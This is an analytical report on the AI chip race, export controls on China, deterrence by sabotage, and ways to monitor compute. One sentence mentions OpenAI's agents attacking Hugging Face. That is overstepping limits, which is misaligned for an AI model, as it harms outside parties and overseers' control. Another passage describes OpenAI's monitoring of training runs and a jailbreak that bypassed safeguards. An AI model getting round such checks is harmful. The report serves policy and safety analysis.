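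Both slowdowns also followed accidents that OpenAI could not ignore. The slowdowns show that a leading developer can stop for weeks in the middle of a race, which is impossible in some models of racing. Stopping for many months, or before anything has gone wrong, would require a far greater sacrifice and has not been tested.

### Safety budgets and ratings

Safety work competes with other work for the same chips, and OpenAI did not keep an early promise to reserve a share for it. In July 2023 the company promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned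 that month and wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. In this case safety research suffered from having too few chips, because OpenAI gave other work priority.

By August 2026 OpenAI was using far more compute to monitor its models. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and it covers all reinforcement-learning training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. 刘 reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. A developer that could not get more chips would therefore have to do about 17 percent less of that work. One with spare chips could run the monitoring without slowing down, which is a modest point in favor of large orders.

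Anthropic's safety spending has probably grown too. Its yearly spending on R&D compute roughly tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6 percent of R&D compute in one week in July. At that share of the higher amount, safety compute would cost about $750 million a year. To spend that much in 2025, Anthropic would have needed to devote about 18 percent of its R&D compute to safety. So unless the share has fallen by two thirds or more, Anthropic is doing more safety work than before, though its capability research has grown by a much larger amount.

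The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, has outside experts grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

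OpenAI and Google DeepMind did slightly better in December than in the July 2025 edition, whereas one might expect grades to fall if growing competition steadily wore safety down. Changes in the method could account for part of the improvement, and companies can raise their grades by publishing more documents without changing what they do. The December grades also came months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

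A single set of grades cannot show why the leading companies scored higher than the rest. Being ahead may let a company be more cautious, but the leaders may also have had more safety researchers from the beginning, and some of the others may worry less about catastrophe.

### Chip debts and release dates

Many critics worry that the need to pay for chips could lead AI developers to compromise safety. A company that owes tens of billions of dollars for chips needs revenue, and a new model brings in revenue, so the company might release the model before it has finished testing it.

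Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how strong this pressure is. The payments due in the year after September 2026 come to about $1.4 billion a week, slightly more than its weekly revenue in the third quarter. Yet its cash, short-term investments and unused credit would cover about two years of payments at that rate. If delaying a new model by a month cost it 10 percent of that month's revenue, it would lose about $570 million. That is less than half a percent of those funds, so it could afford many such delays.

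A slowdown lasting years would be harder for Anthropic to afford. Even if it could escape the roughly one quarter of its commitments that are conditional or come with a right to terminate, the rest would cost about $80 billion a year until the end of 2030. That is more than its current revenue, even before salaries. Anthropic has to keep growing, and it may doubt that it can do so with old models while competitors release new ones.

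Chip debts should therefore have little effect on whether a company spends another two weeks on testing, and a much larger effect on whether it would accept a pause of a year or more. This fits OpenAI's behavior in August. Its quarterly loss was almost twice its revenue, so it depended on investors who were already unhappy, but pausing training for two weeks did not threaten its survival. OpenAI could also use the chips for smaller experiments, monitoring or customers in the meantime.

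Financing terms can create sharper deadlines than the debts themselves. For example, Google's offer to buy more of Anthropic's stock depends partly on revenue targets. If sales were slightly short of a target as its deadline approached, releasing a model a month early could be worth billions of dollars. Lenders and investors could reduce the temptation to release early by allowing extra time when a developer delays a model for safety reasons.

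Developers have yet to feel much of the pressure from today's orders. OpenAI signed its lease in Ohio in August 2026, after its executives had dismissed the warnings about testing, and it will start paying only when the first buildings are ready, by 2028. By then, Anthropic will be paying under older contracts for chips that it ordered on the assumption of rapid growth. If its models then turned out to need a long pause, Anthropic would have to ask its suppliers for relief, find other customers for the chips, or carry on without pausing.

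## Competition for chips between states

Governments watch their rivals' data centers mainly for security reasons. A model trained in one could hack into another country's power grid, guide drones or help design better weapons. If a government responds by building its own data centers, its rival has the same worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another less safe, even if neither plans to attack. The United States has also been able to forbid the sale of the best AI chips to China because American companies design them. States in an arms race can rarely restrict a rival's supplies in this way.

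### How build-ups feed on each other

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with equations in which each country reacts to the other's arsenal. A simplified version for data centers is:

own capacity = own needs + r × rival's capacity

Here r is the strength of each country's reaction to its rival's capacity. Suppose two countries each need 10 gigawatts for civilian purposes and r is 0.5. Both end up with 20 gigawatts. If one country's civilian needs rise by 3 gigawatts, it ends up with 24 and its rival with 22, although neither has become more hostile. If r is 0.8, both start from 50 gigawatts, and the same increase raises them to about 58 and 57. If r is 1 or more, the build-up stops only when a country runs out of money, power or chips.

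Nobody has measured r for data centers. It is probably well below 1 today, because companies buy most AI chips to serve customers or keep up with other companies.

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and a state can't tell whether its rival is preparing to attack or to defend. AI chips meet the second condition because the same chips can serve either purpose. For example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to defenders and presented the release as defensive. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on competition with China, quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who saw the release as a weapon and said the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

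### Whether arms races lead to war

In a 1979 study, the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace counted each pair of enemies in the two world wars as a separate case. In 1983, Paul Diehl merged such cases and defined arms races differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up. Susan Sample later found a link between build-ups and war in disputes between major powers before the Second World War but not after it, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

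Even the older link does not prove that arms races cause wars, because countries that expect to fight have a reason to arm first. The fairest reading is that a build-up between hostile states is a warning sign of war and sometimes makes war more likely.

These studies measured military forces and spending, and chips differ from weapons in several ways. A warhead can destroy a city as soon as an army has it, while a data center adds to a state's power only if developers use it to build better models and the armed forces learn to use them. Chips also become outdated much faster than warheads. This makes old stockpiles matter less, but it also makes it harder for a country to stop buying, because it would soon fall behind. Companies would buy most of these chips even if every country were friendly, so a government can easily mistake another country's commercial growth for preparation for war.

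### What governments are buying

In the United States, companies buy far more AI chips than the government does. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. A month later Amazon promised to spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for federal agencies. OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio would need 10 gigawatts, nearly eight times as much.

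China's government has a more direct role. According to Anthropic, it has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). Its "AI+" program pushes industry and public bodies to adopt AI. Press reports in November 2025 said the government had also told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

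Huawei is the main beneficiary. Eric Xu, its chairman at the time, said in autumn 2026 that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take almost the whole market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, names Cambricon as the other major beneficiary.

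Huawei could hold a large share of the Chinese market and still supply little computing power compared with Nvidia. An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and those it makes in 2027 only 2 percent. The percentage can fall even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing faster. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

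The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on Washington for chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners plan to use 1 gigawatt. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. At 3,000 to 3,500 watts per chip, 35,000 chips need only about a tenth of a gigawatt.

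Europe's plans are smaller than those of individual American companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Five of them would together need roughly 1.5 to 1.75 gigawatts of power. Europe is therefore barely a competitor in a race to build the largest models, although it may still want enough computing power to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

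### US controls on chip exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export license. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rules have changed often:

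| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100; Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Thresholds based mainly on TPP | Stopped sales of the A800 and H800; Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
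| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | The administration reversed it three months later |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | BIS began to approve sales to China |
| May 2026 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Confirmed that they need licenses wherever they are |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access | Data centers abroad need a license to serve Chinese companies on a significant scale |

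Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that controls have tightened overall since 2022, though with many reversals. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* gives the H20 as one example of a reversal. The May 2026 guidance was disputed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months without licenses, but Trump administration officials disagreed about whether this loophole had ever existed.

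The January 2026 rule was the largest opening. By 11 May, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and comparable AMD MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the car maker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

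An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The approved chips would therefore have given Chinese companies about half the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They also exceed what Huawei could offer. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, each with roughly 80 percent of an H100's speed.

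Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports so far were "minimal". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China even where it had approval.

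### The turn towards tighter controls in late 2026

Controls on shipping chips did not stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. A company in Beijing could train a model in Malaysia on chips it was not allowed to buy. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied such capacity, was under US investigation for possibly diverting chips to China.

The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, counting linked sites together. That is about 750 H100s. xAI's Colossus 2, a frontier AI data center, has nearly 1,900 times as much. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception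 for many American-owned buyers there. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores older license requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about Commerce's delay in restricting Megaspeed, but he told CNBC on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

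Many in Congress disagreed. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) had made public the license figures and the claim that Nvidia had proposed to sell through possible smuggling fronts. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December.

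According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's approval cleared the way for Congress to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. Congress had not passed the package as of early December, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

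### The argument that a national lead buys time

Anthropic argues that export controls on chips would make AI development safer. In its view, Chinese developers have excellent researchers but too few chips. If the United States stopped chip smuggling, remote access to chips and the copying of American models, American developers might be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. With China further behind, companies would feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would be less afraid to regulate. Anthropic also thinks that a larger lead would give Washington more influence over Chinese safety practices.

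The paper cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. This evidence supports the fear that people will misuse AI more than the fear that they will lose control of it, since a model that refuses malicious requests can still have dangerous aims of its own.

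In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, chip controls that keep the follower short of chips give the leader more than seven months of extra safety research if the leader stops.

That condition is the weak point, because a two-year lead over China would not ease the race among Anthropic and its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google. None of the paper's policy recommendations is for American developers to slow down, and one is to promote American AI around the world. Anthropic also gains commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. For controls to improve safety, the United States would need a way to make its own companies use the extra time, such as a common rule.

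### How far China is behind

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

This gap is surprisingly small given the difference in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that, if it tightened its controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In Gan's formula, the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so American research would be 3.3 times as fast at the same level of capability. If American developers have had an advantage close to that, Chinese developers must be making up for it in other ways.

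One way states compete for chips is over access to American ones. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At Epoch AI's standard costs, that would equip about a tenth of a gigawatt of data center capacity. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which the November rule is meant to prevent.

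Another is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

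Anthropic calls this industrial espionage. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and American companies object mainly to rivals breaking their terms of service and disguising who they are. The law is unsettled enough that Anthropic wants Congress to declare such attacks illegal.

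The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek fit the second view better. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted, less than 1 percent, yet it was among China's strongest developers. However, Anthropic could count only exchanges from the accounts it caught, and a small number of well-chosen answers can still be valuable.

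If distillation explains much of the small gap, chip controls alone cannot produce a two-year lead. A developer would also have to keep its best models away from rivals, either by detecting rivals who use them or by not releasing them. But a follower that depends on copying would find it hard to overtake the leader, so the leader could worry less about being only a few months ahead.

### The argument that controls make the race worse

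The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls raise the risk of conflict. Officials in Washington have come to believe that the first country with human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage, and the controls reveal this belief to Beijing. This gives China strong reason to treat AI as a struggle for survival. In Richardson's terms, the controls may reduce China's capacity now but raise r, the strength of its reaction to American data centers.

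Taiwan is the most dangerous place for this to happen, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that TSMC's chips were helping American companies get close to human-level AI. The controls could also weaken a reason for restraint, because a country that cannot buy its best chips from Taiwan has less to lose from a war there.

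China has already retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The essay adds that the controls block international work on AI safety, because global rules cannot work without China. It quotes a 2017 warning from Amodei, now a strong supporter of controls, that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Some of the essay's claims look weaker now. It describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, but the Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as companies linked to the military, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Ending the controls also wouldn't remove the reasons for rivalry, because both governments would still want AI for their armed forces and would still distrust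 each other.

Critics also say that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market fits this account. But some of the shift to Huawei would have happened anyway. China launched its big chip programmes years before October 2022, as Anthropic points out, and Beijing has discouraged purchases from Nvidia.

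The effect also depends on what the United States restricts. Controls on chips give Huawei customers, while controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make for them. Chinese factories cannot get the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and they struggle to make enough fast memory. So far the limits on production have outweighed the added demand, which is why Huawei can dominate its home market and still run short of chips. This could reverse over ten years if sales in the protected market pay for machines and memory that China can't make today.

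Selling H200s to China takes customers from Huawei, but it also gives Chinese developers more computing power. In one year, the sales would have given them more than Huawei's leading chip could. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, said that getting more American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and did not think it would slow China's efforts to make its own. The extra computing power matters more than Huawei's lost customers if the most dangerous period comes in the next two or three years, as Anthropic expects, but the lost customers may matter more if it comes in the late 2030s.

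### Data centers as targets

A government that fears a rival's AI could try to stop its development by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

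Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has a strong reason to sabotage a rival's project if it sees that the rival is about to build AI far more capable than people. The state's survival is at risk either way, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone may die if it loses control. The state could begin with spying and hidden interference in training, go on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centers. They argue that because each side knows the other could do this, neither would gain by rushing ahead alone. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

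A simple calculation shows where critics disagree. An attack makes sense for a government only if:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise succeed, q is the chance that the attack stops it, L is the loss if the project succeeds, and C is the harm from attacking, including retaliation. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be twice as bad as the war an attack might start. If the attack were certain to work, it would be worthwhile if p were above 50 percent. If it had an 80 percent chance of working, p would have to be above 62.5 percent. If it had only a 50 percent chance, it would never be worthwhile.

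In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments could know p or count on a high q. Outsiders can see a missile launch, but they can't see how close a model is to a dangerous level, so a government might attack too early or wait too long. An attack may also achieve little, because a developer can copy a trained model's file to other sites and continue in another data center if it loses one. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, raised similar doubts about the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

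In a reply published later that year, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence does not require certainty. They said that governments routinely act on incomplete intelligence and that AI companies are poorly protected against spies. They also argued that critics must offer a better way to prevent a reckless rush.

The reply is persuasive about hidden sabotage, which states already use against one another and which carries less risk of war. It is much less persuasive about bombing. The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead a state to bomb a rival's data center. A nuclear-armed country might well treat an attack on its largest data center as the start of a war, in which case deterrence would have caused the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

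The size and location of the sites that house large chip orders affect whether a rival state would attack them. A 10-gigawatt campus, such as the one planned in Ohio, is impossible to hide, and destroying it would cost its owners hundreds of billions of dollars. Spreading the same chips over twenty sites would make an attack less likely to succeed, and so less tempting. It would also make it harder for a rival to see how much computing power was there, and the rival may then overestimate it.

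## How chips can be monitored

A government that can't count its rival's chips may fear a larger build-up than the one taking place. An agreement to slow AI development also means little if each side has to take the other's word for it. Compute monitoring tries to solve both problems by keeping track of who holds AI chips, where they are and what they are computing. It also helps officials enforce export controls. These purposes call for different information:

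| Purpose | What the monitor needs to know |
|---|---|
| Enforcing export controls | Where each exported chip is and who uses it, including over the internet |
| Warning of a build-up | Roughly how much capacity each company or country has, and how much is on the way |
| Verifying a limit on research | What every large group of chips is computing, and that no large group is hidden |

A monitoring method can work well for one purpose and be useless for another. For example, proof that a chip is in Malaysia helps an export official but doesn't show whether the chip is training a dangerous model.

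### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, compares compute with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone who has an algorithm can copy it for free, but a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip. Large data centers are also hard to hide, officials can count chips and work out how fast they calculate, and very few companies can make the chips.

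*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how few companies advanced AI chip production depends on. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors at a handful of factories could therefore record nearly every frontier chip before it reached a buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would be too large and complex. China's factories are not secret, but Beijing would presumably admit foreign monitors only under an agreement.

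A year before Sastry and colleagues, Yonadav Shavit described how governments could use chips to check whether developers follow rules on training. Under his proposal, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a random sample of chips against those records.

Random sampling makes chip monitoring practical. If a secret training run used 1 percent of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time, whether the company had 30,000 chips or 3 million. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about.

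Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed monitoring could threaten privacy and concentrate power. A government that can see what every large computer is doing could misuse that ability.

### Sales records and chip registries

Chip makers know the first buyer of each chip they sell. A chip registry would combine their sales records with reports that owners would have to file when they move, resell or scrap a chip. IFP recommends that BIS, the US export-control agency, build one from chip makers' customer information.

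Much of this monitoring is already possible. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. A regulator with access to sales records should be able to trace more chips to their owners.

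A registry would cost little compared with the chips, since it is mostly paperwork. Companies are more likely to object to losing secrecy. Anthropic already worries that its suppliers can learn its plans from what it orders, and a leaked registry would reveal every developer's plans to its competitors. Publishing only totals, perhaps several months late, would reduce this problem.

The registry's chip totals would be enough to reveal a build-up. They might also help slow it, because rivals could respond to the number of chips a company had received instead of a headline about "up to" 5 gigawatts. If the registry included firm orders, governments would learn of new capacity a year or more before it started running.

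Registries are much less reliable when people lie. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is less than 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, so leaving them out would hardly change an estimate of the world's capacity. But 140,000 H100s in one place would have exceeded the leading data centers of mid-2024, and a registry without those chips would not reveal such a site.

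### Customer checks by cloud companies

A registry lists a chip's owner, but many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which know which customers use their chips and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that these companies already collect most of the data a regulator would want, including the type of chip, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. The companies need this data for billing and fraud detection. The paper cites a judgment that using it for monitoring is "highly feasible".

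Customer checks (often called know-your-customer rules) would require cloud providers to verify who each customer is and who ultimately owns it. Banks have done the same for decades. The checks take staff time and may drive away customers who value confidentiality. They can also fail when a customer uses another company to conceal its identity or divides its work among several providers. They would not cover a developer that uses its own data centers, because no cloud provider is involved.

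These checks can matter more for enforcing export controls than location checks do. IFP reports that the White House claims the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. A location check would not have revealed this, since it would have found the chips where they were supposed to be.

The November 2026 rule on remote access has a threshold of only about 750 H100s. Nobody could detect so few chips from outside the building, so enforcement depends heavily on the cloud companies' records.

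Two members of Congress proposed the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the act would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, and a company could lose a large customer by reporting it.

### How a chip can show where it is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

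maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose an exporter says that its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after contacting it. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit would be 600 kilometers. The chip therefore cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

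A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. Indirect cable routes and busy networks add delays, so a reply after 25 milliseconds could come from Hainan or from a badly connected building in Johor. Officials should treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate. The method also needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centers, because reply times measured from another continent could not distinguish Malaysia from China.

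Manufacturers and lawmakers disagree about whether chip-tracking technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's own representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

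Foster's account is plausible, because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. This software works for owners who want to know where their chips are, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a well-funded owner determined to defeat it. For example, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

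The main objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that such checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. It adds that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips went.

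The campaigners' argument about privacy is stronger, since the server measures how far away a chip is and needs no access to the work it is doing. The security objection is harder to dismiss, because any software that answers outside messages must be defended against attack, and foreign buyers may not believe that it only reports a location. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed chip tracking.

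### Finding data centers from outside

Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission. The most distinctive feature is the cooling equipment, which ordinary warehouses and offices don't need on that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Commercial images cost little compared with a data center. They also raise fewer privacy objections than inspections, because they show only what is visible from the sky.

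Satellites can reliably find sites as small as one-hundredth the size of a gigawatt campus, so they are well suited to warning of a build-up. They are much less useful for verifying a limit on training, because 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in AI laws, in about two months at peak speed, or about five months at 40 percent of it. A site of the same size with newer chips would need less time.

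Images of a finished data hall from outside don't show whether it is still waiting for chips or contains old ones. Electricity use gives a better idea of how much equipment is running, and infrared images can show waste heat. Epoch AI combined satellite images with permits and company documents to locate sites that house 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government that searched harder could find many more.

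Smaller sites leave fewer traces of every kind because they employ fewer people and use less power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI needs fewer chips, finding hidden chips will become impossible before any other part of monitoring does. They point out that most proposals for international agreements focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden chips.

The earlier governments started a registry of AI chips, the fewer untracked chips they would have to find. If they tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for those sold before tracking began, and these lose value with each new generation.

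People can reveal sites that satellites miss. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026, would reward people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). IFP wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear weapons material. Such tracking could give Washington some confidence that a rival had no large hidden sites, but the rival could not check how Washington reached that conclusion.

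### Checking what the chips are computing

Inspectors can enter a site, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a registry. This needs trained staff but no new technology. Developers fear that inspectors could see or steal their models. Visits must come at short notice, or the owner can prepare for them.

A chip looks the same to an inspector whether it is training a new model or answering customers. IFP describes four ways to find out what it is doing:

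| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Meters | Sensors outside the chips record power use or other signals | The operator may disguise the work |
| Features built into chips | The chip gives a signed statement about the work it has done | Owners may tamper with it, and older chips may lack it |
| Spot checks | A trusted computer repeats a small part of the work and compares the results | It needs access to secret models and data |
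| AI inspectors | A trusted AI reads private records, reports whether the rules were kept, and has its memory erased | Both sides have to trust the AI |

None of these methods is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. Both sides would find it especially hard to trust an AI inspector while developers still struggle to control their own models.

Some of the most detailed test results come from meters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that used power, network and chip activity to identify training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But that figure is weak evidence of how well the software would catch an operator who is trying to cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites two 2026 studies whose methods recognized ordinary training 97 to 98 percent of the time. Their detection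 rates fell below 50 percent against some disguises they had not been prepared for.

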